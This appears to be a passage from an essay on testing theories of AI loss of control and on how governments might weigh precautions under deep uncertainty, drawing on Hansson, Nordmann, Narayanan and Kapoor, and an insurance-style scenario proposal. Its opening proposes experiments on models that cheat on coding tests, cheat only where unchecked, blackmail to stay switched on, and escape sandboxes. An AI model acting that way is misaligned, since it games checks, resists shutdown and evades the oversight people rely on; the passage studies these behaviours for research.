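Researchers could take a model that cheats on coding tasks and retrain it with better tests, so that cheating no longer earns reward. If misspecified rewards caused the problem, cheating should fall everywhere, including in tasks that nobody scores. If the model learned to cheat from human examples, better tests should make less difference outside the tasks they cover. If the model has aims of its own, it should stop cheating where it expects to be checked and continue elsewhere. The last two results could look alike, so the researchers would also have to vary whether the model expects to be checked.

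In another experiment, researchers could train two models in the same way but leave stories of blackmail and rebellious machines out of one model's training text. If human-like faults explain the blackmail, the model trained without those stories should blackmail much less often. If blackmail is just a good way to stay switched on, both models should arrive at it by reasoning.

The theory of alien aims needs a correct prediction that the other two theories can't also make. It should predict preferences that no human has and that training didn't reward, and these preferences should stay the same when a question is reworded. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models already act strangely when given exotic inputs designed to break their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system has no reason to face such inputs. Testers could avoid this objection by using new situations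 that aren't designed to confuse the models, and by publishing their predictions before running the tests. If they searched many models carefully and found no such preferences, the theory would lose a good deal of support.

Barnett and colleagues' view also implies a prediction. If developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear, then fixing the cause of one break-in should make similar behavior less common in stronger systems, even in new settings. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect the fix to work in the cases developers thought of and fail in others. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox again. One repeat within a few months is weak evidence, because the developers had little time to fix anything. The rate of such incidents over the next several generations of models would be much stronger evidence if both sides wrote down their predictions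 beforehand.

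## What each verdict justifies when decisions must be made

A government may have to decide what to do about the loss-of-control scenario before anyone knows whether it will come true. It can act without believing the scenario, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. But it would run out of money if it acted against every scenario that nobody has refuted, so it has to consider how likely the scenario is, how much harm it would do, and what a precaution would cost and achieve.

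### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 1,000 if the scenario came true. If the scenario's probability is p, the precaution saves 1,000p on average, so it pays when

1,000p > 1, or p > 0.001

If the scenario has a probability of 0.01, it will almost certainly not happen, but the precaution is still worth ten times its cost. Someone can therefore reject the scenario as a forecast and still support the precaution.

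A precaution that costs 1 and averts a loss of 1,000 is worth its cost, on average, only if the scenario's probability is above 0.001. The absence of a refutation doesn't show whether it is, because an unrefuted scenario could have a probability of 0.2 or one in a billion. If a government spent 1 on each of 10,000 unrefuted scenarios, and each had a probability of one in a million, it would spend 10,000 to avert an expected loss of 10.

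Estimating the probability of each assumption helps more, even if the estimates are rough. The ranges used earlier for A, B and C put the loss-of-control scenario's probability between 0.015 and 0.34. That whole range is above 0.001, the threshold for a precaution that costs 1, so people at either end should accept the precaution. If it cost 100, the threshold would be 0.1, and they would have to settle their disagreement first.

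Precautions don't always work, and they can last longer than anyone planned. One that works a tenth of the time has a threshold of 0.01. If it works every time but the government pays for it for 20 years instead of one, with no extra protection, the threshold is 0.02. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) describes a precaution that lasted too long. In the early 1980s, countries barred men who have sex with men from ever donating blood, because of HIV. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when he wrote.

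A pause can also end on time. In July 1974 biologists suspended certain experiments with modified DNA, and in February 1975 they agreed to resume them with safeguards. Anyone who proposes a temporary halt to AI research should estimate its downsides both if it ends on time and if it lasts longer than planned.

The threshold is least helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss would be a billion times as bad as taking the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above one in a billion, and nobody can tell whether the probability of a scenario about AI in 2035 is above or below that. The precaution may also have a tiny chance of causing an equally large loss. The decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and we may have no idea.

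### Mere possibility arguments

People often recommend a precaution without saying how probable the harm is. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls this reasoning a mere possibility argument if it concludes that we should or should not do something only because doing it could have some consequence. In the negative version, we should not do A because it can lead to B, which should not happen. In the positive version, we should do A because it can lead to something we want.

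Such an argument can be good enough to act on. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody warns him that it could be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. He would give up only a moment's fun to avoid a chance of death, so even a minute probability meets the threshold. Nothing good could come of pulling the trigger. Halting AI research would mean giving up far more than putting down a pistol does, and the research might do a great deal of good.

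We can also invent as many of these arguments as we like. Hansson points out that almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war. Since the same is true of the alternatives, this possibility gives us no reason to prefer one action over another. We hear about only a small selection of the possibilities, and that selection may be biased if only one side of a dispute has money or passionate supporters.

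In 1969, for example, some people feared that a substance called polywater would turn all the natural water on Earth into more of itself and end life. Chemists soon showed that it didn't exist. Hansson says there was no obvious reason to single out this scenario from the other chemical doomsday stories someone could have made up.

He proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, someone might object to nanotechnology because it could lead to brain implants that control people's behavior. But it could also lead to implants that help disabled people move again.

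In the test of alternative causes, we check whether an equally good or bad outcome could just as easily happen without the action. Some people supported nanotechnology because it might provide cheap ways to desalinate seawater. Hansson replies that biotechnology might do so instead, so without a credible design the argument supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

### Halting AI and speeding it up

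The argument for a halt is that AI development could lead to people losing control, that this must not happen, and that development should therefore stop. An opponent can reply that AI might also help scientists stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions. If this is no less plausible than a loss of control, and matters as much, the argument fails. It doesn't follow that development should continue, because, as Hansson notes, two possibilities of equal weight only cancel out.

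Whether the argument passes the test of alternative causes depends on who stops building the systems. If one company halts and its rivals don't, people could still lose control of a rival's systems. A worldwide halt avoids this problem because no one would be building them. But Hansson allows the alternative harm to be of a different kind, so an opponent could suggest that countries might go to war over enforcing the halt.

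Supporters of faster AI development argue that it could lead to a cure for cancer. It could also leave developers less time to discover an AI's unintended aims, and keeping control of AI seems at least as important as curing cancer. A cure might also come from AI developed at the present pace, or from biologists who hardly use it. Supporters can answer that an earlier cure would save people who would otherwise die waiting. That benefit does depend on speed, but they would have to show how faster AI development would bring the cure forward when trials on patients take years.

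Neither the argument for halting AI development nor the argument for speeding it up is good enough if it relies on possibility alone. Evidence that today's systems already pursue unintended aims would strengthen the first, and specific examples of research that AI has sped up would strengthen the second.

A weakness of Hansson's tests is that they make warnings easiest to dismiss where we know least. To avoid bringing probabilities back in, he lets an alternative defeat an argument if we can't tell which of the two possibilities is more plausible. An inventive opponent can nearly always find an opposite possibility that nobody knows how to rank against the original. Betz, in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, treats these arguments as preliminary and expects more detailed ones to replace them.

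In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a five-step procedure:

1. Look for possibilities that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make them more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by whether they are new, have no limits in space or time, and interfere with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from the future, and choose a course that we could still defend.

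The loss-of-control scenario would probably get stuck at the second step. Hansson's example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Scientists compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found no difference in autism rates. Nobody can compare worlds where people lost control of AI with worlds where they didn't, so research is more likely to make the scenario more precise than to refute it.

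The scenario looks serious by all three standards in the fourth step, because a loss of control would be new, could be permanent and worldwide, and would disrupt the economy. The fifth step supports minor precautions, since a government that lost control of AI would struggle to defend having refused to pay for a few tests. The step is less helpful with drastic precautions. If a government halted AI for 20 years and later learned that there had been no danger, people would disagree about whether it had acted reasonably given what it knew at the time.

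### Turning "if" into "then"

Some critics think ethicists should spend much less time on such scenarios. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complains that speculative ethics starts with something that might become possible and ends with a duty that applies now. For example, it is reasonable to say that if we could conquer aging, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some people go from this to claiming that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, without showing that the treatment is possible.

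One of Nordmann's examples is the argument that if machine intelligence gives machines ever more agency, we need to change our criminal codes to hold them responsible. He contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues, which led people to ask whether the warming would continue and how to stop it. He thinks we should concentrate on present conditions, because they determine whether the "if" will come true.

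He also complains that ethical concern is scarce, so spending time on incredible futures leaves less for current problems. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* likewise argues that the focus on existential risk from AI distracts from harms we can already observe.

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of our most important ethical projects would be off limits. An unlikely event can be bad enough to deserve preparation. She called speculation a red herring, because what matters is working on whatever is most valuable.

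One of Roache's examples was the fear, which led to a lawsuit, that the Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes. Hansson answers that particles with at least as much energy constantly hit the Earth from space. This is a better reason not to worry than the lack of a theory of dangerous black holes, and it resembles his test of alternative causes, since similar collisions happen without the collider. But somebody had to take the fear seriously to find that answer, so Roache was right that it deserved some attention, although Hansson is also right that we can now stop worrying.

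Nordmann's point about scarcity is also partly right, since examining a scenario, like any other precaution, takes time from other work. But some work helps with both present and future problems. Researchers who look for unintended aims in today's systems protect current users and also learn about assumption B. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School takes a middle position. It argues that the more we have to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical our conclusions should stay. By that standard, the loss-of-control scenario is a good way to study what correcting an AI system requires, but it is too speculative to determine the details of a law on the systems of 2035.

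### Whether to use probabilities of catastrophe

A government needs at least a rough probability to compare a scenario with a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), accept that talk of existential risk has to be somewhat speculative, because concrete evidence may come too late. But they say governments must set priorities, and point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. They describe speculation as "laundered through pseudo-quantification" in their subtitle.

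Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, reads them as arguing that forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events shouldn't inform policy unless the system is purely physical. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path because it is purely physical, whereas the future of AI depends on what companies and voters decide. Hickman replies that probabilities for such events are useful, including for policy. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a stake in the answer.

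Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the decision, and skeptics are usually told that the decision implies a probability anyway. If a government refuses to pay 1 to avert a loss of 1,000, it is acting as if the probability of the loss were below 0.001. If it would pay 1 but not 50, it is acting as if the probability were between 0.001 and 0.05. But the government may instead refuse because it thinks the precaution won't work or would violate someone's rights. Even when a decision does imply a probability, that doesn't make the probability accurate.

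Doubt about the numbers doesn't automatically favor doing nothing, either. One reader told Narayanan and Kapoor that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would increase the risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, makes a related point about experts, who are known to make mistakes that a rational decision-maker should allow for. Suppose experts put a scenario's probability at 0.0001, but there is a 2% chance that their analysis is wrong, in which case the probability is 0.1. The overall probability is

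0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

This is about 20 times the experts' figure and above the threshold of 0.001. But most of it comes from the 0.1, which also needs support.

Giving every outcome the same probability still requires judgment, because the probabilities depend on how we divide the outcomes. If the two outcomes are that people keep control of AI and that they lose it, the probability of losing it is 1/2. If we count sudden and gradual loss as separate outcomes, the total probability of losing it rises to 2/3. Betz notes that most Bayesian statisticians seem to concede that all prior probabilities involve subjective judgment.

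Some planners therefore don't use probabilities and look for a policy with acceptable results in every scenario on a list. The table shows how this might work for AI. The costs are invented, and they include both the policy and any disaster it fails to prevent.

| Policy | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | AI is safe and would stop a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Test and monitor | 400 | 1 | 1 |
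| Halt | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |

If the list contains only the first two futures, a planner who wants to limit the worst result will choose a halt, because its loss never exceeds 100. Adding the pandemic makes a halt the worst choice by that rule and monitoring the best, although nobody has shown that the pandemic is likely. Betz credits Hansson with the point that, under deep uncertainty, deciding what counts as possible can matter as much as choosing the decision rule. A planner who counts every unrefuted future as possible can probably find a disaster that counts against any policy.

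Rough probabilities can help with this decision. If we consider only the first two futures, monitoring has the smallest average loss when the probability that AI is dangerous is between about 0.002 and 0.25, so people who disagree about whether it is 0.02 or 0.2 can still agree to monitor.

This is close to the advice of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that suit a range of risk estimates. But they also want those policies to do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Monitoring meets that stricter requirement only if it has other benefits, such as catching ordinary faults. The requirement also rules out precautions that, like most insurance, are worthwhile only because of a small chance of disaster.

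### How insurers could price disasters that nobody has seen

American insurers already estimate losses from attacks that have never happened, because the federal terrorism insurance program requires it. In one exercise, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning and spreads radioactive cesium about 10 kilometers downwind. The program asked insurers to estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' claims, but not the probability of the attack. The scenario didn't have to be likely to be included, and including it only required insurers to estimate their losses.

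*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing something similar for AI and adding probabilities. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would then combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and start on another story.

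A story would have to connect its events through the actions of people, machines or nature, without skipping any relevant step. Ideally, it should include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. Security agencies could step in when the terrorist asks for the design or tries to get into a laboratory.

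This standard is stricter than admitting any story that hasn't been refuted, because the writer has to describe a mechanism. But the story can still contain unlikely assumptions, and in that case the underwriters give it a low probability afterward.

Carpenter and colleagues use a model to show what an analyst who ignores imagined disasters would miss. Suppose a disaster has a 0.01 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, and the analyst has a 0.2 chance of taking it into account anyway. On average, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

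(1 − 0.2) × 0.01 × $10 billion = $80 million

The calculation assumes that the underwriters are right. If the true yearly chance is 0.0001, the expected loss is $1 million a year. Someone who ignored the disaster would be off by $1 million, while the underwriters would be off by $99 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious underwriters could make this kind of mistake and that estimates of imagined losses lack a "reality check."

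Carpenter and colleagues' main safeguard is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, who can then judge a frightening story very improbable. That should help with exaggeration by the writers, but not with errors that both groups share. The underwriters also need to know which details of a story should affect their estimate, which Carpenter and colleagues leave open. A radioactive bomb going off at the exact corner and hour described in a story is almost impossible, but one going off somewhere in an American city is less so. Adding up the expected losses from overlapping stories would also count some disasters twice.

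They don't want a story alone to determine policy. They warn that imagining the end of the world doesn't justify the most restrictive regulation, and that planners should also consider how people would respond to the threat. Under their proposal, a scenario accepted for consideration should be given an estimate, but any precaution must still be worth its cost.

### What would narrow the disagreement

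People could name a precaution before they argue about the probability, because a general question such as "Should we worry about losing control of AI?" has no threshold probability above which the answer is yes. If the question is whether companies should spend 1% of their computing budgets on looking for unintended aims, people can find a threshold once they estimate how much the search would reduce the risk. If everyone's estimate of the scenario's probability is on the same side of that threshold, they don't have to agree on a number.

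To test whether detailed stories distort the estimates, researchers could adapt the experiment about the invasion of Poland. They would give one group of underwriters the full story of a nerve-agent attack and another group a one-sentence description of any such attack. If the first group gave the higher probability, the agency would know that the detail in its stories was raising the estimates of the people who were supposed to check them.

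An agency could also seal its list of AI scenarios for two years and then compare it with the incidents that occurred. It should count the scenarios that didn't happen as well as the ones that did, since a long enough list will match some incidents by luck. The comparison would test the estimates for common incidents much better than those for catastrophes, which should rarely occur in two years whether or not the estimates are right.

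Governments could learn more about how much harm precautions do by giving them end dates and recording how often they actually expire. If temporary limits on technology usually end on time, a pause in AI development would do less harm than its critics fear. But some of the disagreement is about values, which such records can't resolve. Two people could agree that a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and delay a cancer drug by five years, and still disagree about whether to pause.
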